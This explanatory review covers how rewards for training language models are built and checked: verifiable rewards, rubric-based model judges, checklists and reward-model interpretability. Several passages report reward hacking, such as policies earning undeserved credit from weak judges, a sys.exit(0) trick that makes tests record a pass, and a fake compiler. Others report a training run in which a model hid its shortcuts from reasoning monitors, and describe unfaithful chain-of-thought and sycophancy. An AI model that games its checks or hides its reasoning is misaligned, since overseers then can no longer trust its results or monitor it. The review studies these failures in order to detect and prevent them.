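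The result partly supports both sides. The original model could write 96% of a good answer, but it could not pick the right choices at the other points, and each of those choices affected the rest of the answer. Making the original model favour its own most probable answers produced no gain on these problems. Training also seems to have made the answers less varied. In 256 attempts, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems, while the mixture of the two models solved 67.5%.

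DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero is also consistent with both views. The team noted that the pretraining data contained many examples of reasoning, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model did not have to learn reasoning from scratch during reinforcement learning.

### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

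*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blamed contamination, meaning that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen completed 54.6% of the problems exactly, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) recounts that only correct rewards led to lasting gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern of contamination in the newer Qwen3-8B.

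Contamination may not explain every case. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that a model can already be good at a type of task without having seen the test, and that this also affects what reinforcement learning appears to achieve. Others propose that clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, such as reasoning in code. Critics reply that this effect is too small to explain the gains.

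Gupta and Joshi regard the cause of the random-reward gains as unresolved as of late 2026. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Much of the evidence about RLVR therefore comes from small models in a family known to have been trained on some of the tests. A developer can guard against this by testing on problems written after the model's pretraining and comparing the results with those of a run that uses random rewards.

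### Deciding whether a task can be checked

Many tasks have some parts that a program can check and others that it can't. A developer can separate them before training with these steps:

1. List what a good answer must do, with each requirement on its own line. For the landlord's letter, a summary might have to give the new rent and the month, stay under 40 words, invent nothing and read well.
2. For each requirement, ask whether careful people with enough time would agree on who has met it. They would agree about the rent and the word limit, but not always about what reads well. Requirements that depend on taste need human preferences or a rubric.
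3. Ask whether a program can settle the remaining requirements. Agreement between people isn't enough: DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because their correctness was hard to determine automatically. Turning a task into a multiple-choice question makes it easy to check but rewards lucky guesses.
4. Test the program on answers that should pass and answers that should fail. The first group should include the right answer in different words, units and formats. The second should include empty answers, copied questions and plausible mistakes. When DeepSeek prepared programming problems for R1, it discarded tests that correct programs failed and kept those that caught faulty ones.
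5. Run the program on the current policy's answers and have people read some that it accepted and some that it rejected. Look especially for one kind of wrong answer that passes on many prompts.
6. Measure how often the policy passes. If it always or never does, the check may be accurate but GRPO will learn nothing from it.
7. Repeat the fifth step during training, and keep a stricter check that never contributes to the reward. If the reward rises while results on the stricter check do not, the policy has probably found a gap.

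A program can check a summary of the letter by counting its words and searching for the new rent and "May". But the summary "The boiler inspection is in May and the new rent starts in June" would pass the search for "May" even though it gives the wrong date for the rent increase. To catch that error, the program would have to extract the date of the increase and compare it with the letter, or the developer could ask the model to give the date in a separate field.

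## Rubrics and model judges for tasks without a checkable answer

In late 2022, researchers at Anthropic used a language model to make some of the comparisons that people had made before. In their method, Constitutional AI, the model used a list of written principles to judge which of two answers was less harmful. The researchers then trained a reward model on these choices and on people's choices about helpfulness. In 2023, a Google team tested reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) on summaries. They compared the RLAIF policy and a policy trained on human comparisons with a supervised model, and people preferred the two policies' summaries to the supervised model's about equally often.

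Constitutional AI changed who supplied the labels but kept the scalar reward model. Newer methods often replace that model with a language-model judge and a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes a constitution, which applies the same principles to every prompt, from a rubric written for one prompt.

### Grading a reply to a patient

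Suppose a patient writes, "I've taken ibuprofen for my back for two weeks and now my stools are black. Should I worry?" Ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, and black stools are a sign of bleeding, so the patient should see a doctor the same day. A short answer says, "Stop taking the ibuprofen and see a doctor today." A long, informative answer ends by suggesting that the patient wait a week to see if the colour changes. For each answer, a judge model marks each item of a rubric as met (1) or not met (0).

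| Item | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to see a doctor today | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Tells the patient to stop taking ibuprofen | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains that ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions that iron tablets also turn stools black | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests a different painkiller | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$ and $c_j$ is the judge's mark, the reward is

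$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The short answer scores $8/15 = 0.53$ and the long one $10/15 = 0.67$. If GRPO compared only these two, the long answer would get an advantage of +1 and the short one −1, so training would make the dangerous advice more likely. The judge marked every item correctly, but adding up the points lets three useful extras outweigh the one thing the patient most needs to hear.

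The developer could raise the first weight above 7, the combined weight of the three items that only the long answer meets. A longer rubric would need an even larger weight. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a gate that sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential item, or only partly meets two or more of them. With the first item marked as essential, the long answer gets zero and the short one still gets 0.53. However, one wrong mark on an essential item can reduce a good answer's reward to zero.

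The Huawei team tested the method on questions about images. Its average score on 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than ordinary RLVR's, depending on the training data. The method also changed how the items were checked, so the gate may account for only part of the gain.

### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a Scale AI paper presented at ICLR 2026, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained policies on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, with 7.5 items on average, and labelled each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers per question, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and GRPO updated the policy.

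The team tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In one, the judge marked each item and a formula added up the weights, as in the example above. In the other, which worked better overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The main baseline was a judge that scored from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than that baseline on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would be, for example, a rise from 20 points to about 26.

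A further experiment shows where the gain comes from. The team trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
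| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by almost eight points, so a large part of the improvement did not need a rubric. Rubrics that applied the same general criteria to every prompt, such as being correct and concise, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Rubrics also helped weak judges. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the two scores were almost the same.

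The study did not include a reward model trained on human preferences, so it does not show that rubrics work better than RLHF. GPT-4o-mini judged both the training answers and the HealthBench answers, so the HealthBench scores could favour a policy that had learned the judge's quirks. The GPQA-Diamond result is less vulnerable to this bias because those questions have known answers.

### Checklists compared with reward models

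*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison that Gunjal's team left out. The team wrote checklists for 130,000 requests from real chatbot users. To build each one, they had small models produce answers of varying quality and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model list the ways an answer could fail. The Qwen model then scored two new answers from 0 to 100 on every item, and the team averaged 25 scores per item to reduce noise. When a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains the letter R three times, they averaged the program's result with Qwen's score.

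The team kept the 40% of answer pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO. They repeated the training with two scalar reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same 72-billion-parameter judge but no checklist.

| Test | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge, no checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict, per prompt | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
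| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

Checklists did best on the first three tests, which measure whether a model follows detailed instructions, but Skywork did better on the last two, which use general chatbot requests. The paper's title therefore overstates the results, although checklists were the only method that didn't lower any of these scores. The comparison also used an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters and did not include the more accurate 8-billion-parameter model that followed it.

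On the first RewardBench, checklists predicted safety preferences with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for the Skywork reward model and 90.5% for the ArmoRM reward model. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that their method is no substitute for safety training. In early runs, the policy sometimes exploited the checklist by writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The team then added an item to every checklist that required the answer to address the request directly, without irrelevant material, and in a suitable tone.

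### Comparing a free-form answer with a reference

When a known answer can be phrased in too many ways for a program to recognise, a judge model can compare the policy's answer with a reference. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that strong language models given a reference answer mostly agree with people on whether a response is correct. They used a 7-billion-parameter judge and based the reward on the probability it assigned to the response being correct, instead of a strict 0 or 1.

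A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with this judge beat the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct by 8.6 percentage points. The larger model is general-purpose, so the gap reflects training on these tasks as well as the quality of the judge. Rule-based checks could get worse as the team added free-form questions from more subjects, which is a more direct argument for the method.

This extends RLVR to questions such as "Why does ice float?", where comparing an answer with a reference can show whether it is right. It helps less with the patient's question, because two replies can both match a reference and still differ in how clear, kind or complete they are.

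### DeepSeek-V4's judge

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the V4 family of models, describes a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before giving its verdict. This reward model replaces the scalar ones that DeepSeek used for R1.

DeepSeek first used GRPO to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Programs and tests supplied the reward for tasks that are easy to check. For the others, the company prepared training data with rubrics, and the policy itself served as the generative reward model that judged its answers. Reinforcement learning trained the same network to write answers and to assess them, so an improvement in its reasoning could help with both. A single final model then learned to imitate more than ten of the specialists.

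DeepSeek reports that this made the scores highly robust and required only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Its description of the method omits the number of annotations, the rubrics and any comparison with a scalar reward model. The report is therefore good evidence that a leading developer of open models considers the approach practical, but outsiders can't tell from it how much the approach improved the model.

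A policy that judges its own answers may approve its own errors. If it has wrongly learned that black stools are harmless, it may write this in an answer and then approve it. A rubric protects against the errors it covers, but not against others. If the rubric requires advice to see a doctor today, the judge only has to check that the answer includes it, even if the judge has learned the same error about the symptom. A judge from another model family may make different errors, though the earlier tests with pairs of reward models suggest that different families also share some weaknesses.

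Companies differ in how they use rubrics and in how much they publish. According to Shan and Shao, Step-Audio-R1.5, a 2026 audio model, combines criteria about sound with a preference reward model, so at least one developer still uses learned preferences. Yu and colleagues published their reward formulas, how each item is checked and how they trained their judge. The judge learned from marks supplied by several larger models and marked 95.0% of items correctly in a held-out test. They give much more detail than DeepSeek, but they describe a research experiment on an open model, and companies may train their main products differently.

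### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge can pick the better answer because it is longer or better formatted, then mark the rubric items to fit that choice. Training may encourage this if it rewards the judge only for its final verdict. Chen and colleagues tested for this problem on pairs of answers that had written human feedback. Another language model turned the feedback into item-by-item assessments, which served as the standard.

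| Training of the judge | Final verdicts correct | Item verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a larger model's assessments | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Then rewarding the final verdict | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| Then rewarding both, with guidance from reference rubrics | 76.7% | 65.8% |

Rewarding only the final verdict made the judge more accurate overall but less accurate on individual rubric items. To correct this, the team trained a separate model to compare two answers on one item at a time, without access to the other items or the judge's final verdict. The team then rewarded the judge for agreeing with this model. This raised both kinds of accuracy, although about a third of the item verdicts were still wrong.

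The improved judge was also useful for training. The team repeated the DPO experiment of Viswanathan and colleagues with an 8-billion-parameter version of the judge, and the resulting policy scored 56.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with 55.1 for Skywork and 54.6 for checklists.

### Judges that give credit too easily

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

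$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $B$ is the judge's bias, such as scoring answers higher for length, flattery or self-praise. As with other rewards, the main danger is that the policy learns to increase $B$.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly this happens. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies also graded the answers but had no influence on training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

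At regular intervals, the team looked at the items for which the policy had just started earning credit and counted how many of these credits all three panel models rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of training, most of the reward the policy gained from the weak judge was undeserved. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge similarly. *Rubrics as Rewards* also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which is another reason to treat that paper's HealthBench gains with caution.

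The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, an item asked for several things and the judge gave credit for only some of them. In 35%, the judge counted something the answer implied but did not state. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered the right topic but not the specific point. For example, a judge might accept "keep an eye on your symptoms" as advice to see a doctor.

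Limiting each rubric item to one requirement should reduce the first kind of mistake. To reduce the second, Yu and colleagues limit the information the judge receives. If an item has a checkable value, such as a time shown in a picture, a language model extracts the value from the answer without access to the correct one, and a program compares the two. They also withhold the picture from the judge, so it can't fill in details that the answer left out.

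Developers can detect gaming by grading some answers with a second, stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* recommends doing this every 20 training steps on prompts unlike those used in training. A gap between the two judges' scores that grows as training continues is a warning sign. The size of the gap alone means little, because one judge may be stricter than the other.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. As the policy learned to meet the criteria unprompted, the two probabilities moved closer together. In all four main runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. The weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end, so they gave no sign that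 training should stop.

### Longer answers that meet the rubric

A strong judge doesn't solve the problem in the patient example, where every mark was correct but the worse answer scored higher. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern in the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

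After training, the policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual accuracy, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The rubrics help explain this, because 90.2% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted material. Errors and unwanted material are harder to cover in a rubric than required facts, because nobody can list every false or irrelevant statement a policy might add.

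The panel consists of language models, which may share mistakes, and the team trained only one policy per setting. But model judges more often err by favouring long answers, so the panel's unfavourable ratings of these long answers are fairly convincing. The finding also affects how to read HealthBench results, because about three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's own rubrics goes to things an answer should contain. A policy can therefore raise its score by covering more points without giving better advice overall.

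Adding rubric items about mistakes may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written pitfalls from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that predicting a policy's mistakes is hard for language models. A developer can instead read the answers that training produces and add items for the faults in them, as Viswanathan's team did with the overviews.

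### Rubrics written by models and by people

Model-written rubrics can be much worse than human-written ones when two answers are hard to tell apart. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses RubricBench, a set of answer pairs whose surface features often mislead judges.

| Judge | Criteria | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | None (scalar reward model) | 61.0% |
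| GPT-5.4 | None | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Written by the judge | 60.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | None | 55.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Written by the judge | 59.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Learned from preference data | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Written by people | 83.1% |

GPT-5.4 did no better with its own rubrics than with none. The weaker GPT-OSS-120B, when given human rubrics, made the right choice far more often than GPT-5.4 did without them, so the main difficulty on this benchmark is knowing what to look for. Models tend to write criteria that both answers meet, such as "clear and complete". People more often name the detail that separates the two answers, such as a missing safety warning.

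Sun's team nearly closed the gap by learning criteria from about 36,600 preference comparisons. They asked a model what distinguished the preferred answer from the other and pooled its replies. They then learned how much to weight each criterion and which criteria suited a given prompt. In each round, they looked for pairs that the criteria still got wrong or only narrowly right, had a model write plausible but worse answers, and added criteria that exposed their faults.

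Training a rubric writer on preferences does not guarantee good criteria. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) alternated between training a rubric writer and training a judge, rewarding both when the final verdict matched the recorded preference. They reported an average gain of 4.7% on reward model benchmarks, but when Sun and colleagues tested the system on RubricBench, it was right on only 48.6% of pairs, slightly worse than guessing.

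In the earlier HealthBench experiment, model-written rubrics did as well as human ones, which seems to contradict the RubricBench results. The results probably differ because the models in the HealthBench experiment had a good reference answer to work from. Without one, the score fell from 35.9% to 32.0%.

### Where human judgement still enters

Most of these methods use people's judgements at an earlier stage. Sun's criteria came from a dataset of preferences, and Chen's judge learned partly from human feedback. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the best model-written rubrics relied on reference answers as a substitute for expert advice. DeepSeek still needed some human annotations. A developer also has to decide which rubric items are essential, and in the patient example that decision determines which answer wins.

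People are also needed to check the judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel's marks with those of human graders in medicine and science. The three models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet rubric items. Human graders agree with one another about as closely on similar tests, but the three models could still share mistakes.

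Human rubrics still have their clearest advantage in safety. On the safety questions in RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B chose correctly 92.5% of the time with human rubrics and 83.8% with the learned criteria. Sun's team attributes the difference to rare, high-stakes details, such as when to refuse a request and which warnings to include.

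## What can be inspected in each kind of reward

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers, with a short explanation for beginners. The policy writes a clear explanation and a function that divides the sum of the numbers by their count. The function works on ordinary lists but crashes on an empty one because it tries to divide by zero. The developer learns different things about this answer from each kind of reward.

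| Kind of reward | What the developer sees |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 2.3 |
| Checking program | Test failed at line 14: `average([])` raised `ZeroDivisionError`, expected `None` |
| Rubric judge | 3 of 5 items met. Missed: "handles an empty list" and "shows an example of the function in use" |

The score of 2.3 shows whether the answer is good only if the developer compares it with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The failed test shows the exact fault in the code but nothing about the explanation. The rubric covers both, but the developer has to trust the judge's verdict on each item.

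"Transparency" can refer to several properties, and a reward can have some of them without the others.

| Question | Scalar reward model | Checking program | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one read the rule? | No, it is spread over billions of parameters | Yes | The criteria, but not how the judge applies them |
| Can one learn why this answer got this score? | Only through experiments | Usually, from the test that failed | Partly, from item verdicts and written reasons |
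| Can an outsider repeat the scoring? | Yes, with the model's weights | Yes, with the code, the tests and the same software | Only with the rubric, the instructions and the same judge model |
| Is it public who set the standard? | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes for the rubric, rarely for the judge |

People cannot always reproduce a reward that they can read. Anyone who downloads an open reward model will get nearly the same scores as its developer, although nobody can read the rule that produces them. A rubric is easy to read, but the judge model that applies it can give a different score on each run, and the company that runs the judge can change or withdraw it. Developers also have a reason to keep tests and rubrics private, because later models may train on anything on the web.

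### What readable code leaves out

A programmer who reads the tests can work out whether a given function will pass. Predicting what training will produce is much harder, because an unlimited number of functions pass the same tests. Some of them only store the expected results, like the fake compiler that one coding agent wrote.

Some weaknesses are outside the tests. Many systems run tests as a separate process and read its exit code, where 0 means success. If the policy's code calls `sys.exit(0)` before the first test, the process stops with a code of 0 and the system records a pass. Anthropic's *From shortcuts to sabotage* (2025) describes this trick. A reviewer could study every test and miss the problem, because it is in how the system decides whether the tests passed.

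The readable code behind a verifiable reward is more useful once someone has noticed a model exploiting it. The developer can find the faulty line, correct it and rerun the program on old answers to count how many were wrongly rewarded. Correcting a reward model usually means retraining it, which can change its scores for unrelated answers.

### Splitting the score into attributes

One way to make a reward model more informative is to have it predict several ratings instead of one. ArmoRM, one of the reward models in the earlier comparison with checklists, predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network reads the prompt and chooses a weight $g_i(x)$ for each rating $r_i$, and the score is the weighted sum:

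$$r(x, y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i(x, y)$$

Suppose the function for averages gets 0.5 for correctness, with a weight of 0.7, and 0.9 for coherence, with a weight of 0.3. The total is $0.35 + 0.27 = 0.62$, and the developer can see that the correctness rating lowered it. The developer can't tell from the ratings that the empty list caused the problem, or see how the model arrived at each rating, just as with an ordinary reward score. The label "correctness" describes what people rated in the training data, but the model may predict that rating from a confident tone.

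Results listed by Chen and colleagues suggest that a reward model can give separate ratings without losing much accuracy. ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, scored 90.4% on the first RewardBench and 67.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 93.8% and 67.3% for a Skywork model with 27 billion. But separate ratings don't stop style from affecting the score. SteerLM-RM, a 70-billion-parameter model that rates verbosity separately, scored only 52.5% on RM-Bench, where guessing scores 50%.

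### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Researchers who have a reward model's weights can also study it by scoring a very large number of answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That took about 128,000 scores for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma.

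The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE", and 4.34 to "love". Words such as "murderers" and "Hitler" were near the bottom, at about −9.5. The word "pathologist" was also near the bottom, at −9.25, close to "killers" at −9.31. The developer probably didn't intend that, and a benchmark of ordinary answers would be unlikely to reveal it.

Several patterns appeared across the ten models:

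- Their rankings differed widely, even between models from the same developer, so one reward model can't simply stand in for another.
- They tended to overvalue common tokens.
- They distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones. A question with a negative slant reversed this.
- They gave low scores to references to some identity groups, including Black people, Jews and gay people.

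Christian and colleagues suggest that the low scores for identity groups may be a side effect of training models to be harmless. If labellers often rejected hateful answers that mentioned a group, a reward model could learn to give the group's name itself a low score. The search found the low scores but doesn't establish their cause.

One-word answers are also very different from the paragraphs that reward models usually score. Scoring every two-token answer with a Gemma model would take more than 65 billion scores. For longer answers, the team used a method that follows the model's gradients towards high-scoring text, and again found differences between models and bias against identity groups. This kind of search can find problems nobody suspected, but it can't show that it has found them all.

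### Switching off a preference for formatting

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a reward model that responds to formatting. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to recognisable things, such as the Markdown symbols for headings and bold text.

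The method has four steps:

1. Have GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text.
2. Run both versions through the reward model and measure how much more active each feature is on the Markdown version.
3. Keep the ten features for which this difference is largest and most consistent across pairs.
4. Set those features to zero whenever the reward model scores an answer.

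The team tested six reward models built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer looks more impressive, rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points, while overall performance held steady. Because the team changed the features directly, this is better evidence than a correlation that formatting influenced the reward models. Changing the features also corrects the bias without retraining.

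The method shows only part of what a reward model does. The autoencoders came from the original language model and reproduced the reward models' internal states well only in the first ten layers, probably because training on preferences had changed the later layers too much. Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, which handle surface patterns, so the method shows little about how a reward model scores content. Passing the internal state through an autoencoder changed scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points before the researchers removed anything. They also had to suspect a bias towards Markdown before they could write the pairs that exposed it.

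### A judge's written reasons

A generative reward model or rubric judge can generate a written explanation of its verdict, but the explanation may not describe what led to the verdict. Chen and colleagues found that some of the reasons given are wrong, and even an accurate reason may not be the one that determined the verdict. For example, a judge could reject a function with the correct explanation that it crashes on an empty list, even though the judge would have accepted a better-formatted answer with the same fault.

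Experiments show that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) added hints about the answer to questions and looked for cases in which a hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of these settings they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. These models were answering questions rather than acting as judges, but a generative judge is the same kind of model and writes its reasons in the same way.

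A developer can test a judge's stated reasons by changing one thing in the answer and scoring it again. If removing the headings changes the verdict on the criterion "handles an empty list", formatting affected that verdict, even if the judge gave a different reason.

Another approach is to calculate the score directly from the item verdicts. In the learned rubrics of *Support Vector Rubrics*, the preference for one answer over another is

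$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i$$

where $\alpha_i(x)$ is how relevant criterion $i$ is to the prompt, $w_i$ is its general importance and $z_i$ is the judge's verdict, from −1.25 to 1.25. The method chooses up to six criteria from the prompt alone, so the judge can't pick criteria to suit an answer it already favours. A developer can see exactly how much each criterion contributed to the result. The reason for each verdict $z_i$ is still hidden inside the judge.

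### When a penalty hides the evidence

Developers also read the policy's written reasoning to find out how it earned a reward. A model that plans to store the test answers may write down the plan first. If the reward also depends on the reasoning, training can teach the model to leave such plans out.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example of this from a Google training run, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

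According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also increased by 26% during the same run. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same percentage, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 112 to about 459. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

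In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change. Both figures come from a small experimental run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ in larger runs. It may also differ between developers. Cheng reports that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which could make it easier for them to leave things out.

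Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The risk applies to all three kinds of reward, because the penalty could come from a reward model, a program that searches for forbidden words or a rubric judge. DeepSeek's safety reward model scored R1's reasoning as well as its replies, which could have had a similar effect. Scoring only the final answer puts less pressure on the reasoning, but Anthropic's experiments show that models still often leave out important influences on their answers.

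### What developers publish

Outsiders can learn who set the standard only if the developer or an insider tells them. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues published details including how they chose their labellers, parts of the labelling instructions, a survey of the labellers' backgrounds and the main training settings. A year later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omitted details of the dataset and training method, citing competition and safety. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes this part of the training data only as "human preference and tool-use data". Some of what is known about the people who rate ChatGPT's replies in 2026 comes from the internal documents that Cox obtained.

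*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) criticised developers who often described reward models as central to their results but released very few of them and published little about how they trained or tested them. The paper also argues that costs, rewards and preferences are different concepts with different histories, and that RLHF tends to treat them as the same thing. A choice between two answers records what one person preferred under particular instructions. Using it to measure how good an answer is requires a further assumption, which the published score doesn't show.

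Part of this criticism is now out of date. Researchers can compare well over a hundred reward models on public benchmarks and download many of them, as the studies by Christian's and Sun's teams show. But most of these models were not used to train the leading chatbots, and reward models differ so much that findings about one may not apply to another.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes details that developers should disclose, including how they selected and trained the people who gave feedback, how they chose the examples, what kind of feedback they collected and how they checked its quality. Outsiders could score companies on these disclosures. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* already does this for other items, such as whether Google names its web crawler and explains how websites can opt out.

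Companies have been more willing to publish descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Outsiders can use these documents to see what each company is aiming for and hold it to that standard. Anthropic has also said that it uses the constitution in training, including to rank possible answers, which connects the document more closely to the reward. But readers can't tell from either document how much weight each principle carries in the reward, or whether training achieved what the document describes. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o even though its Model Spec already prohibited flattering users. A reward based on users' ratings, which outsiders could not inspect, had favoured flattery.

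Developers have some good reasons not to publish a reward model. Competitors could train on its scores without paying for human comparisons, and anyone with the weights could search for text that the model scores far too high. Auditors need the same access to find such text. A company could give them that access under a confidentiality agreement, then publish the results and the labelling instructions without releasing the weights.

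## What each kind of reward costs

Every reward involves four kinds of cost. Developers pay to build it, to score each answer with it, and to keep it accurate as the policy changes. They also pay for the computing that generates the answers and updates the policy. For a run with $N$ answers, the total is

$$C = B + U + N(s + g)$$

where $B$ is the cost of building the reward, $U$ is the cost of upkeep, $s$ is the cost of scoring one answer, and $g$ is the cost of generating that answer and learning from it.

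| Cost | Reward model | Checking program | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building ($B$) | Comparisons by people or by a model | Problems with known answers, tests or simulated software | A rubric for each prompt, often with a reference answer |
| Upkeep ($U$) | New comparisons and retraining | Closing gaps in the tests and adding harder problems | Revised rubrics and checks by a stronger judge |
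| Scoring ($s$) | One pass through a model that writes no text | Matching an answer or running tests | A language model reads the answer and writes verdicts |
| Training the policy ($g$) | Depends on the policy's size and the length of its answers | The same | The same |

### The price of a human comparison

As of 2026, Lambert puts the price of one human preference at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. A judgement from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent.

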